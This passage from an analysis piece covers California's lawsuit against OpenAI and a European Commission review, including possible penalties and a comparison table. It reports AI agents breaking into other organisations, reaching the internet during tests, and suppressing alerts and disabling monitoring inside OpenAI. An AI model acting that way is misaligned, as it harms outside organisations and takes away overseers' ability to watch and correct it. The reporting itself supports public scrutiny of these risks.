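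Claude's break-ins support OpenAI's claim that the problem isn't unique to it. But that may not help OpenAI in court, because a danger that every major lab has identified is easier to foresee. OpenAI also had its own warning in May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet.

Boone reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its November research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, which would leave even fewer findings with a documented response. But the state also accuses OpenAI of leaving most of its incidents undisclosed, so withholding information has become risky too. How companies respond will probably depend on which of these allegations does OpenAI more damage.

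The total penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, it would be about $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, if the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged incidents once. It could run into billions if the court counted every customer whom a misleading statement had reached. Any changes the court orders would matter more for safety, since a judge could in principle require monitoring during tests or outside checks on that monitoring.

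A week after suing OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling appears to have become public by early December, and a contested case of this size could take years.

| | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
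| Companies concerned | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who decides | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | A judge in San Francisco, subject to appeal |
| What it could impose | Restriction or withdrawal of a model; fines of up to 3% of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Changes in business practices; loss of profits; $2,500 per violation |
| Main point in dispute | Whether the AI Act covers accidents during research and testing | Whether OpenAI misled the public and knowingly took excessive risks |
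| State in early December 2026 | Assessing replies; no formal investigation yet | Suit filed; no ruling yet |

Neither authority has yet ordered a frontier developer to repair anything, so neither has shown that it can get a working repair. Both acted only after AI agents had broken into other organisations. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone usually has no such incident to point to, and most of the findings in the Belfer count rested on evaluations alone. The Commission could use its powers on that basis, but it hasn't publicly done so.
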